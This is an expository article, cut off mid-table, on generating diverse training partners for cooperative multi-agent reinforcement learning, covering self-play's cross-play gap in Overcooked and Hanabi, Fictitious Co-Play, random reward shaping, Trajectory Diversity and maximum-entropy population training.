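# Diversity-guaranteed self-play: generating varied training partners for multi-agent learning at low computational cost

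## Why agents trained with themselves fail with strangers

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents (programs that choose actions) learn by trial and error how to earn a high numerical reward in an environment they share. The simplest way to train an agent for a two-player game is self-play, in which it learns by playing with copies of itself. Self-play did very well in competitive games such as Go and poker. In cooperative games, where both players receive the same score, an agent trained this way can play almost perfectly with its own copy and then fail with a partner from another training run, or with a person. Training the agent with a varied group of partners is the usual remedy, and it helps, but each partner normally needs its own training run, and a run that reproduces an old partner wastes compute. Researchers are therefore interested in methods that produce variety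 with little compute, and especially in methods that guarantee that each new partner differs from the earlier ones.

### Policies, returns and conventions

A policy assigns a probability to each action an agent could take next, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. An episode is one play of the game, and H is its length in steps. The return J(π₁, π₂) is the expected total reward over an episode when policy π₁ controls one agent and π₂ the other. Many papers use a discount factor slightly below 1 to shrink later rewards, but this doesn't change the arguments below. Researchers model such games as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes (Dec-POMDPs), in which the agents share one reward but act separately, each based on its own partial view of the game.

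Self-play searches for the policy π with the highest J(π, π), the expected return when π plays with itself. Cross-play pairs policies from separate training runs to test whether they are compatible. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, pair a player from run A with one from run B, swap their seats, average the two returns, and then average over many pairs of runs.

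The two scores usually differ because of a convention, which is one of several workable ways to coordinate and succeeds only if both partners follow it. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both conventions. Zero-shot coordination means working well with an unseen partner without further training. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes it from the older problem of ad hoc teamwork, where an agent typically learns about its teammates during play and the teammates may be of any kind. Later papers use the two terms almost interchangeably.

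### Overcooked and Hanabi

Two test games recur in this research. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first, which is based on the video game Overcooked. Two chefs move around a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it, and each delivery earns the team 20 points. A chef has six actions (four moves, waiting, and "interact"), and an episode in the paper's experiments lasts 400 steps. The five standard kitchens pose different problems. In Cramped Room the chefs mostly need to avoid bumping into each other, while in Counter Circuit the good strategy is to pass onions across a counter. Both chefs see everything in this game, but its successor, introduced in *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), hides information, for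 instance by showing the current recipe to only one chef.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a benchmark. Two to five players work as a team to build five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared tokens to give a hint that points out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or one rank. Discarding recovers a token. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero. There are too few hints to identify every card, so good teams use conventions that give hints meaning beyond their literal content.

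### How wide the gap is, and why it opens

Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents with one self-play method, varying the random seed and the network architecture. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. One agent would hint a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but a partner from another run would read the same hint as "play your second card".

In Overcooked, the drop in score is more uneven. Gessler and colleagues trained ten self-play agents for each kitchen. The score fell from 163 in self-play to 59 in cross-play in Counter Circuit, but only from 259 to 257 in Cramped Room, since that kitchen offers few good strategies. The drops are larger in OvercookedV2. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) lists self-play agents whose scores fall from 172 to 36 in one kitchen and from 145 to −81 in another.

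Cross-play scores only loosely predict how well an agent plays with people. In Hanabi, a strong self-play agent scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed. When Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play with it, the members averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. Carroll and colleagues tested their Overcooked agents first with a human proxy, a policy that imitates recorded human play. The self-play agents struggled to match even an agent that simply copied people. Chirra and colleagues treat good cross-play between runs of one method as necessary but not sufficient for zero-shot coordination.

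Self-play does well at Go because an opponent's unexpected moves usually help the agent. In a cooperative game, a teammate's unexpected move can ruin the agent's plan. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small game trees. In the competitive one, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the person blunders. In the cooperative one, it expects the person to help it reach 8 points, but gets 1 when the person takes the other branch.

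Incompatible conventions explain only part of the gap. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that a self-play agent controls both seats and therefore chooses which situations it trains on. A new partner can lead it into situations it has never met, where its policy may be nonsense even if the two agents' conventions don't conflict. Gessler and colleagues isolate this effect in their Button Game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a bulb. Whichever button she presses, the bulb has an odd number for one animal and an even number for the other, so Bob can always tell which animal she saw. Ten self-play pairs still failed in cross-play, because each Bob had only learned the bulbs his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

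The same team then tested a method in Overcooked that addresses only the policies' unfamiliarity with states that arise with other partners. They let the policies play one another, stored every tenth state of those games, and started later self-play episodes from the stored states. No two policies trained together, so they could not form a shared convention. Cross-play rose from 138 to 193 in the Forced Coordination kitchen, close to the self-play score of 200, and from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit, still 44 points below self-play. In one OvercookedV2 kitchen, where partners have to settle on a convention during the game, the same method scored 161 in self-play and −55 in cross-play. Much of the apparent disagreement between policies in the original Overcooked is therefore unfamiliarity, but fixing the rest calls for training partners that follow other conventions.

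### The two-stage recipe

Most methods supply those partners in two stages. The first stage builds a partner population, a set of K policies π₁ to π_K. The second freezes them and trains one more policy, the cooperator (many papers say "ego agent"). Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, write the aim of the second stage as finding the cooperator c that maximises

(1/K) × [J(c, π₁) + J(c, π₂) + … + J(c, π_K)].

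The best response to a partner is the policy that earns the highest return with that partner, and the cooperator is a common best response to the whole population. The partners are frozen because a partner that kept learning would drift towards the cooperator, and training would again resemble self-play. Fictitious Co-Play, probably the best-known version of this method, fills the population with independent self-play policies and checkpoints saved part-way through training (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*).

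In use, the cooperator meets partners drawn from a partner distribution, in which some partners are more likely than others. Coverage is how much of that distribution is similar to at least one member of the training population. Nothing in the recipe encourages coverage. In a small matrix game, Lupu and colleagues trained common best responses to plain self-play populations, and these did no better in cross-play than single self-play agents.

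### Ten meeting points

Suppose two agents must each choose one of ten equally good meeting points in a town without communicating. The pair scores 1 if they choose the same point and 0 otherwise. (Hu and colleagues use the same game with ten levers.) Self-play produces an agent that always goes to one particular point, so it scores a perfect 1 with a copy of itself. Which point it learns depends on the random seed, so agents from two independent runs choose the same point one time in ten and score 0.1 on average.

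Suppose we build a partner population from such runs. Each run misses a given convention with probability 0.9, so ten runs all miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35. Ten runs therefore find about 6.5 of the ten conventions on average. Finding all ten takes more runs because later runs often repeat earlier conventions. The first run always finds a new convention, the second new convention takes 10/9 runs on average, and the last takes 10. The expected total is 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 29 runs. A method that guarantees a new convention each time needs 10. With a hundred conventions, the figures would be about 519 and 100.

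The arithmetic assumes that seeds land on all conventions equally often. A convention that self-play reaches only once in a hundred runs will take a hundred random seeds on average to appear. Teiletche and colleagues measured how many conventions random seeds find in a game where two agents must meet at any of four equally good landmarks. They trained four self-play policies from different seeds and repeated the experiment five times. The four policies covered 2.8 landmarks on average, close to the 2.73 expected if each policy were equally likely to settle on any landmark. In one of the five experiments, all four policies settled on the same landmark, which would happen by chance about once in 64 experiments. Five repetitions are too few to tell whether the runs favour some landmarks, but they do show that random seeds duplicate one another in practice.

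A useful guarantee must ensure that generated partners are possible to work with as well as different from earlier ones. A partner that never goes to any meeting point is incompatible with every earlier partner, so a test that checks only for incompatibility would count it as a new convention. This behaviour is called sabotage because it lowers the score whatever the teammate does. Training with such a partner wastes compute and teaches the cooperator nothing about real strangers.

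Training with a complete population does not help a cooperator that gets only one try. If the stranger is equally likely to go to any of the ten points, every choice scores 0.1 on average. If the pair plays ten rounds and sees each other's choices, the cooperator can guess once and then go wherever the stranger went, which earns 9.1 out of 10 on average. A cooperator that had trained with an average of only 6.5 of the ten conventions, and had not learned to copy the stranger's last choice, would face an unfamiliar convention about 35% of the time.

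Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, gets around the single-try problem without any population. It trains a policy with a partner whose labels for interchangeable things are randomly shuffled. In a version of their lever game, one lever gives a reward of 0.9 and the other nine give 1. Ordinary self-play picks one of the nine, so separately trained agents choose the same lever only about 11% of the time. With shuffled labels, agents can't agree on one of the nine, so both learn to pull the odd one for a sure 0.9. In Hanabi the shuffled labels are the card colours, and a bot trained this way averaged 15.75 points with the board game club. The method requires the designer to know the game's symmetries in advance.

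### How much a nearby training partner guarantees

How much can the cooperator lose if a stranger resembles one of its training partners? Resemblance can be measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions over actions give to the same set of actions. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Let c be the cooperator, π a training partner and σ the stranger. Suppose that in every situation the action distributions of σ and π are within distance e, and that the return of an episode lies between 0 and some maximum R.

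1. Imagine two episodes side by side, c with π and c with σ, and use the same random numbers in both for the environment and for c.
2. While the two episodes have the same history, c and the environment behave identically in both. The partners face the same situation, and because their probabilities are within e, one can draw their two actions jointly so that they differ with probability at most e.
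3. Over H steps, the probability that the actions ever differ is at most H × e.
4. Identical episodes earn identical returns, and an episode that differs can cost at most R.

It follows that J(c, σ) ≥ J(c, π) − H × e × R. Compared with its score with the training partner π, the cooperator loses at most a fraction H × e of the maximum return. This way of bounding how small differences add up over time is standard in the field. For example, *Multi-Agent Coordination via Multi-Level Communication* (2022) uses a lemma of the same form, in which two processes that differ by at most δ per step have states that differ by at most t × δ after t steps.

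*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) gives a related bound. It calls two policies e-close if the ratio of their probabilities for every action, in every state, is within e of 1. A cooperator paired with a person whose policy is e-close to a training partner's then gets at least (1 − e)^H of its score with that partner. This condition is stricter, since a partner that never takes some action cannot be e-close to a person who occasionally does. The bound also requires non-negative rewards. Its advantage is that the guarantee shrinks towards zero without ever becoming meaningless.

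| Steps (H) | Distance (e) | Largest loss, H × e, as a share of the maximum | Share of the score kept, (1 − e)^H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 10% | 90% |
| 35 | 0.01 | 35% | 70% |
| 400 | 0.0001 | 4% | 96% |
| 400 | 0.001 | 40% | 67% |
| 400 | 0.01 | no guarantee | 2% |

(The two columns use their own versions of e.)

Only the partner's decisions count towards H. A perfect two-player game of Hanabi has at most 71 turns by Bard and colleagues' count of plays, discards and hints, and the partner takes about 35 of them. A stranger who departs from a training partner on one decision in a hundred could lower the score by almost 9 of the 25 points. In Overcooked, which lasts 400 steps, the same rate of departure leaves no guarantee. Guaranteeing that the loss there is at most 10% would require an e of 0.00025, or one different decision in 4,000, and no person matches a bot that closely.

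The bound is so weak because it treats the first departure as catastrophic, whereas a chef who steps left instead of right usually delays the team by only a second or two. Its measure of closeness is also wrong for some purposes. Teiletche and colleagues note that two chefs can follow quite different paths through a kitchen while pursuing the same strategy, such as only carrying onions. Their action probabilities differ greatly, but a cooperator could treat them as the same partner. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) removes H from the formula by comparing whole episodes. If the probabilities of every possible episode under two teammates differ by a factor within 1 ± e, so do the returns. The length of the game still affects e, because small differences per step multiply into large ones over an episode.

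Even when a stranger is close to a training partner, the bound guarantees a good score only if J(c, π), the cooperator's score with that training partner, is high. A larger population improves coverage, but it may lower this score because the cooperator must also work out which partner it faces. Ni and colleagues show the difficulty in a signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions. Bob sees the action and either guesses the number, for +1 or −1, or bails out for 0. Each pair trained in self-play has its own code, out of 24 possible one-to-one codes. A blind guess loses half a point on average, so Bob has to learn the code by remembering the numbers revealed after each round. As the pool of Alices grew, a single Bob trained with all of them drifted into a fixed policy that hardly adapted. A set of specialist Bobs, with a separate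 module to infer which specialist suited the current Alice, performed better.

### Where the compute goes

The costs of the recipe fall under four heads.

- Partner training takes one run per partner in the basic version. The maximum-entropy method above trained five partners for 11 million environment steps each, 55 million in all, and Strouse and colleagues trained 32.
- Cross-play games grow with the square of the population. Ten policies make 45 pairs, and 32 make 496. Hu and colleagues played 10,000 games for every cell of a 12-by-12 table, or 1.44 million games to evaluate one method. Methods that compare partners while training them pay for cross-play then as well.
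- Memory limits how much can run at once. Frozen partners take up space while the cooperator trains with them, and partners that train together take up more.
- The cooperator's own training depends heavily on the game. Teiletche and colleagues used 4 million frames in Overcooked and 80 million in a predator-and-prey game, and a more varied population may well need longer.

Better software has cut the time all this takes. *JaxAHT* (2026), a library that runs both the games and the learning on the graphics processor, cut one partner-generation method from 44 minutes to under 2. It also cut 300 runs of a method that trains cooperators from an estimated 202 hours to about 2, though the processor's memory ultimately limits how many runs fit side by side. Fast parallel runs somewhat favour random seeds, since 29 independent runs can all start at once, while a method that makes each partner differ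 from the earlier ones may have to wait for those to finish. The diversity guarantee still saves compute in the meeting-point game, but whether it saves hours depends on how many runs the hardware can hold.

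## Different random seeds and saved checkpoints

Changing the random seed is the easiest way to get a different partner, since it needs no new algorithm. Fictitious Co-Play, the baseline in much of the later work, also uses half-trained policies saved during each run, which adds variety without extra training.

### How Fictitious Co-Play works

Strouse and colleagues proceed in three steps.

1. They train 32 self-play policies independently. The runs differ only in the seed that sets the initial network weights.
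2. They keep three checkpoints of each policy: the untrained network, the policy at the point where it earns half its final reward, and the finished policy. This gives 96 partners for the price of 32 runs.
3. They freeze all 96 and train the cooperator with them, drawing partners uniformly at random. The cooperator's network has a memory, so it can adjust to what its partner has done so far.

The seeds are there to supply different conventions, and the checkpoints supply different levels of skill.

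The first tests paired the cooperator with a human proxy, a set of self-play agents with other seeds and architectures, and untrained networks, none of which it had encountered in training. The cooperator outperformed three other agents with every group of partners. One of the three came from plain self-play and another from population play, in which 32 agents learn together in random pairings. The third had trained with a policy that imitates people, yet it did worse with the human proxy than the cooperator, which had trained without human data.

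The team then removed parts of the recipe. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per episode across five kitchens.

| Test partner | Full method | No checkpoints | Varied architectures added | Varied architectures, no checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

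The bottom row overstates the full method's advantage, because a third of that method's training partners were untrained networks. The top row is better evidence. Without checkpoints, the cooperator had only played with experts, and it delivered fewer than half as many soups with a middling player. Removing checkpoints also cut the population from 96 to 32, so some of the loss could come from having fewer partners.

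The results held when Strouse and colleagues paired the agents with people. They recruited 114 participants online, each of whom played 20 one-minute games with a shuffled sequence of agents and kitchens. After every second game, participants rated which of their last two partners they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent had the highest average score, and participants preferred it to each of its rivals. The version without checkpoints again scored significantly lower. The full agent also got stuck less, spending 35% of its steps moving, more than any other agent. It divided its cooking between the two pots about as evenly as people did, while the rivals mostly used one pot.

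### When every seed learns the same habit

Nothing in the first step makes the 32 runs differ. They all maximise the same reward, so if one way of playing earns the most reward or is easiest to learn, they may all learn it. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Players in its kitchen game can make onion soup or tomato soup, but tomatoes take many extra steps to fetch. Every policy in the Fictitious Co-Play population cooked only onion soup. When a human partner started a tomato soup, the agent trained with this population ignored this and added onions, which made the soup worthless. More seeds would probably not have helped, since onion soup was the better way to maximise the reward that every run shared.

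In October 2026, Teiletche and colleagues reported a more extreme collapse in a large Overcooked kitchen. They trained 20 self-play policies, in five populations of four, and counted what each pair did. Fetching onions and putting them in the pot made up 80% of the counted actions, fetching a dish 10%, and scooping soup 3%. Serving rounded to zero for all 20 policies. Saved checkpoints did not help, because earlier versions of these policies also fetched onions, only less well.

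Cooperators trained with these populations never needed to fetch onions, so they didn't learn to. Across four scripted test partners, the self-play and Fictitious Co-Play cooperators put an average of 0.00 onions per episode into the pot. They did reasonably well with a partner that loaded the pot and started it. With either of the two partners that only plated and served, both chefs waited for soup instead of cooking it, so the team earned nothing.

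Relying on different seeds may not be the only reason that none of the 20 runs produced a partner that serves soup. A partner that never serves has not learned the game, and this version of Overcooked rewards every subtask, so a pair can earn plenty by loading pots. Longer training or a different reward might have produced servers. Twenty failures also don't prove that servers are very rare. If one seed in ten learned to serve, a set of 20 seeds would still contain no servers about 12% of the time.

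Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a more general limit of checkpoints in *Bidirectional Distillation*. Reusing past policies can cover only behaviour that training has already visited. To save memory, their method copies past policies into a single network instead of storing them all, and then periodically pushes that network away from what the learner does. Without the push, the method performed poorly in a coordination game.

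Other teams have found seeds sufficient. *ConventionPlay* (2026) builds its population from independent seeds because they gave enough variety in its experiments, though it notes that they don't guarantee how the policies will divide into incompatible groups. Its population sizes help explain why seeds were enough. It used 40 policies in a matrix game with eight conventions, and 30 in each of two other games, which had six and five conventions. If eight conventions were equally likely, 40 seeds would miss at least one of them less than 4% of the time. Training five or six policies per convention is a workable substitute for a guarantee when each run takes little compute and no convention is rare.

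In some tasks, partners have few conventions to agree on. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) paired driving agents from five seeds in all 25 combinations, and the mixed pairs succeeded about as often as agents paired with their own copies. Roads probably settle most of what the drivers would otherwise have to agree on, so a population of seeds or a method for finding different conventions would add little there.

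### Random reward shaping

Reward shaping gives an agent small bonuses for useful intermediate events, such as picking up a dish, so that it learns faster. Random reward shaping gives each partner a different set of bonuses, which makes the runs differ more, and each partner still takes one ordinary training run.

Yu and colleagues call their version Hidden-Utility Self-Play. They list the events that can happen in the game and draw a random weight for each. The partner's hidden reward is the sum of the weights of the events that occur. The partner learns to maximise this hidden reward while its teammate learns to maximise the real one. A chef with a large weight on tomatoes can learn to cook with tomatoes, even though the game's reward favours onions.

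They prove that for any fixed partner policy there is some hidden reward under which that policy is part of an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its policy alone. This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because a hidden reward of zero everywhere satisfies it. Every policy is then equally good for the partner, so a learning algorithm has no reason to find any particular one. In practice, the variety depends on which events the designer lists.

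Different weights often produce the same policy, so Yu and colleagues filter the results. They count how often each trained policy triggers each event. They then start a pool with one policy chosen at random and repeatedly add whichever policy most increases the variety of event counts. The filter saves time in the second stage, where duplicates would only slow the cooperator's training, but each discarded policy has already taken a full training run. Cooperators trained this way outscored the baselines when paired with learned human models, scripted partners and real people.

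Later work has simplified the method. Ni and colleagues draw a normally distributed weight for each of six Overcooked events and add it to the usual reward, scaling the weights so that frequent events count for less. A soup needs three onions but only one plate, so the weight for picking up a plate is about three times that for placing an onion. Training a pool took around two GPU-hours per kitchen. They tested on partners generated by the same procedure, so it is unclear how well the pool prepares a cooperator for people or other kinds of agent. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) combines shaping with checkpoints. It trains 12 policies on different mixtures of bonuses, such as those for boiling rice or washing dishes, and keeps three checkpoints of each.

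Random sets of weights can also be similar to each other. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, compared ways of choosing ten sets of six weights. For each set, they trained a small population and a best response to it. Their final agent took whichever action most of the ten best responses chose. As a control, they repeated this ten times with the default weights. The test partners were ordinary agents trained with unknown random weights.

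Purely random weights beat the control by 27%, 36% and 51% in the three kitchens. A stratified draw, which splits each weight's range into ten equal bands and uses every band exactly once, beat it by 95%, 62% and 95%. The random sets had the larger standard deviation, so they would have ranked as more diverse by that measure, but they left more of the range uncovered. Stratifying takes no extra compute and guarantees that no two partners share a band for any weight. This guarantee covers only the rewards, and Yu and colleagues' duplicates show that two quite different rewards can still train the same behaviour.

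### When more partners help

The number of partners worth training depends on the game. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) trained populations of one, two, four and eight agents in four games. These agents learned together, unlike the frozen partners in Fictitious Co-Play. The team measured variety using expected action variation, an estimate of how often two randomly chosen members of a population would act differently in the same situation. Expected action variation rose with population size in all four games.

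Larger populations improved performance in only two of the environments. In HarvestPatch, where six players share apples that regrow only if some remain nearby, agents trained alone did as well as agents from populations of eight. The same was true in Traffic Navigation, where eight players try to reach their goals without colliding. In Overcooked, larger populations produced better agents.

The fourth game was Capture the Flag, played by two teams of two. The researchers rated populations with Elo, the system used in chess to turn results into ratings. They added a population of 16 for this game.

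| Population size | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 751 |
| 2 | 936 |
| 4 | 1042 |
| 8 | 1123 |
| 16 | 1145 |

Under the Elo formula, the population of eight should beat the single agent about 89% of the time. The population of 16 should beat the population of eight only about 53% of the time, though it requires training twice as many agents.

The two games without gains show that variety in actions is not enough. McKee and colleagues acknowledge that a high score on their measure does not necessarily mean that the strategies differ.

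The cooperator also has to be able to use the variety, which the single Bob in the signalling game could not. Ni and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in Counter Circuit when they increased the pool of randomly shaped partners from 5 to 75. A single cooperator improved with the larger pools, but less than their specialists did.

### Measuring influence before paying for partners

If partner variety pays off in some settings and not in others, it would help to know which before training dozens of partners. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization*, propose a measure for this, the Level of Influence. Call the agent in training Alice and the other player Bob. The measure is the mutual information between Alice's reward R and Bob's choice of policy, given Alice's own policy:

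Level of Influence = average over a and b of D( P(R | a, b) ‖ P(R | a) ).

Here a and b are policies of Alice and Bob, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula compares Alice's rewards when she plays with one particular Bob to her rewards across all Bobs. If Bob's policy makes no difference to her reward, the measure is zero and training with varied Bobs is pointless.

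Suppose there are two equally likely Bobs. If Alice always earns 5 with both, the measure is 0. If she always earns 10 with one and 0 with the other, it is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if she always earns 10 with one and 9 with the other, provided the calculation treats 9 and 10 as different outcomes. The measure therefore depends on whether Bob's policy affects the reward, and little on the size of the effect.

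Chen and colleagues estimate the measure from six short self-play runs, one for Alice and five for Bob. They pair four late checkpoints of Alice with nine checkpoints from each Bob run, play six games per pair and compare the distributions of rewards. They tested this on four maps in each of four two-player games, including Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, training with five populations instead of one raised the reward by about 9.9 points on the large map, where the measure was highest, and by 0.16 on a map with obstacles, where it was lowest.

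Within each game, the correlation between the measure and the gain from larger populations was between 0.86 and 0.99, but each correlation is based on only four maps. With four points, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the one for Chicken does. In addition, all the test opponents for a given map were checkpoints of a single run.

In the practical test, each game had a budget of 120 million steps to divide among its four maps. Giving more steps to the maps with high influence produced significantly better average results than an even split in three of the games, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Estimating the influence took another 30 million steps, equal to a quarter of the budget, which the even split did not receive. An estimate from two runs took 10 million steps and worked about as well.

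Using self-play runs to make the estimate brings back the problem of chance. The published algorithm compares the nine checkpoints of one Bob at a time and then averages over the five Bobs, so it detects differences in skill within a run but never compares conventions between runs. In the meeting-point game, a Bob from another run usually learns to go to the wrong place. Alice's score with him would then stay near zero at every checkpoint, and so would the measure, even though varied partners matter a great deal in this game. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that neither self-play nor population play can guarantee a varied set of Bobs on a limited budget, and they leave generating "diversity guaranteed self-play policies with minimal computation cost" to future work.

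## Rewarding partners for acting differently

Different seeds and randomly shaped rewards leave it to chance whether two partners behave differently. A more direct approach adds a term to the partners' training objective that grows as their behaviour diverges. Two such methods became common baselines. Trajectory Diversity (TrajeDi) compares whole episodes, while Maximum Entropy Population training compares the partners' choices one step at a time.

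### Trajectory Diversity

A trajectory is the full record of one episode, state by state and action by action. Each policy makes some trajectories likely and others unlikely, so Lupu and colleagues measure how far apart n policies are by comparing their probability distributions over trajectories. Their measure starts from the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If Pᵢ(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ under policy πᵢ, and M(τ) is the average of the n probabilities, then

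JSD = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σ_τ Pᵢ(τ) × ln(Pᵢ(τ) / M(τ)).

The value is 0 if all the policies have the same distribution over trajectories, and ln n if no two of the n policies can produce the same trajectory. For two policies the maximum is ln 2, about 0.69.

TrajeDi trains the partners at the same time as their common best response, BR, instead of in two stages. It maximises

J(BR, BR) + Σᵢ [J(BR, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ, πᵢ)] + α × JSD,

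where α sets the weight of the diversity term. The partners therefore have to play well with their own copies and with BR while differing from one another.

The plain divergence works badly in long games. Suppose two chefs act identically for 399 steps of an Overcooked episode and always differ on the remaining one. No trajectory is possible under both, so the divergence is already at its maximum and training has no reason to make the chefs differ any further. Lupu and colleagues therefore add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For each step t, they replace the probability of the whole action sequence with

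wᵢ(t) = the product over all steps u of πᵢ(aᵤ | sᵤ)^(γ^|t − u|),

and they average the resulting log-ratios over every t. An action d steps away from t counts with exponent γ^d. At γ = 1 every action counts fully, which gives back the plain divergence. At γ = 0 only the action at step t counts, so the two chefs score ln 2 on one step out of 400, or about 0.002 on average. They can then raise the score only by differing on many more steps.

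The first test was a one-shot game in which one player picks a row of a ten-by-ten table and the other picks a column. Ten cells give a reward of 1. Eight of them each have their own row and column, like the meeting points, but the other two share the first column, so a player who picks that column succeeds whether the partner picks the first row or the second. Lupu and colleagues trained 50 populations of two partners with the diversity term. The best responses reliably settled on the first column, where two different partners can share a best response, and scored as well in cross-play as in self-play. Best responses trained without the term scored barely above chance. But the perfect score depends on both players having used the method. An agent that picks the first column would score nothing with a stranger who always picked the fifth row.

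For Hanabi, Lupu and colleagues started from agents trained with Other-Play, the label-shuffling method, which scored 24.24 in self-play and 23.65 in cross-play. A best response to a plain pool of these agents scored about the same in cross-play (23.66). Adding the diversity term raised the cross-play score to 24.09, with 24.22 in self-play. This reduced the gap between self-play and cross-play from 0.59 to 0.13 points, though the gap was small to begin with. TrajeDi is still in use, and Powell and colleagues used it to build the small populations in their reward-shaping experiment.

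The term is hard to optimise in long games. Estimating its gradient means taking episodes from one policy and weighting each by its relative likelihood under another. Each weight is a product of probability ratios, one for every step. If the other policy's probabilities were 5% higher at each of 400 steps, the weight would be about 300 million, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate.

### Maximum Entropy Population training

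Zhao, Song and colleagues avoid these weights in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* by comparing single actions. In each state s they average the action probabilities of the K partners,

π̄(a | s) = (1/K) × [π₁(a | s) + … + π_K(a | s)],

and they maximise the expected sum, over the steps of an episode, of

R(s, a) + α × H(π̄(· | s)).

R is the game's reward and H is entropy, −Σ p ln p, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. In practice, each partner plays with a copy of itself and earns a bonus of −α ln π̄(a | s) for every action, which is large when the population rarely takes that action. Suppose one of five partners always takes an action that the other four never take. The average probability of that action is 0.2, so the bonus is α ln 5, or about 1.6α. With α at 0.01, the usual setting in the experiments, a partner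 that did this on all 400 steps would gain 6.4 points, about a third of the reward for one soup.

Zhao and colleagues derived this bonus, the entropy of the average policy, from a more obvious measure, the partners' average entropy plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over all pairs. The pairwise measure has no upper limit, and the number of comparisons it needs grows with the square of the population. The bonus has an upper limit and needs one term per partner, and Zhao and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the pairwise measure. With five partners, it saves little arithmetic, since each partner's network has to process the state once either way. The upper limit probably matters more, because an unlimited bonus could outweigh the game's reward.

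The second stage trains the cooperator with the frozen partners but favours the difficult ones. If the cooperator met all partners equally often, it could raise its average by specialising in the easy ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore rank the partners by the cooperator's current score with them, from 1 for the highest score to n for the lowest, and draw partner i with probability

p(πᵢ) = rankᵢ^β / (rank₁^β + … + rankₙ^β).

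They set β to 3 and kept three checkpoints of each of five partners, 15 in all. The hardest of these then gets 23% of the episodes, compared with 7% under uniform sampling, and the easiest gets about one episode in 14,400. Always choosing the hardest partner would amount to maximising the cooperator's worst score. But the rule can't distinguish partners that are difficult from partners that play badly with anyone, so a beginner's checkpoint may take up a large share of the episodes.

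Zhao and colleagues tested the method in the five standard Overcooked kitchens with a human proxy, using five random seeds. Their cooperator outscored those from self-play, TrajeDi and Fictitious Co-Play in every kitchen, even though Fictitious Co-Play used ten partner runs and their method used five. Removing either the entropy bonus or the prioritised sampling lowered the score. Of the three γ values they tried for TrajeDi (0, 0.5 and 1), 1 worked best, so the local version, which should discourage trivial differences, did not help here. When paired with people recruited online, their agent had the highest average score and did about as well as pairs of people.

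A later comparison by Teiletche and colleagues was less favourable. They trained cooperators in four games and paired them with four unfamiliar scripted partners in each game. The table gives the average team reward over five runs.

| Game | Different seeds | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting at one of four landmarks | 1.01 | 0.93 | 1.45 |
| Collecting food that can need two agents | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
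| Predator and prey | 1.21 | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| Overcooked, large kitchen | 63.4 | 40.5 | 33.8 |

The Overcooked scores varied too much between runs for their order to mean much, but they show no sign of an advantage. The team's setup differed from the original experiment's in using four partners without checkpoints, half the entropy weight in Overcooked and β = 1. The one clear gain came in the landmark game, where following a different convention requires moving in a different direction.

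### What the entropy bonus rewards

The two methods are closely related. Start from the entropy of the average policy in some state,

H(π̄) = −Σₐ π̄(a) ln π̄(a).

1. Since π̄ is the average of the partners, this equals the average over k of −Σₐ πₖ(a) ln π̄(a).
2. Write ln π̄(a) as ln πₖ(a) − ln(πₖ(a) / π̄(a)).
3. The sum splits into the average of −Σₐ πₖ(a) ln πₖ(a), which is the partners' average entropy, and the average of Σₐ πₖ(a) ln(πₖ(a) / π̄(a)), which is their Jensen–Shannon divergence.

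So

H(π̄) = average of H(πₖ) + JSD(π₁, …, π_K).

The bonus therefore rewards disagreement between partners and randomness within each partner at the same rate. The following example has two partners and two actions.

| Two partners | Average entropy | Divergence | Entropy of the average policy |
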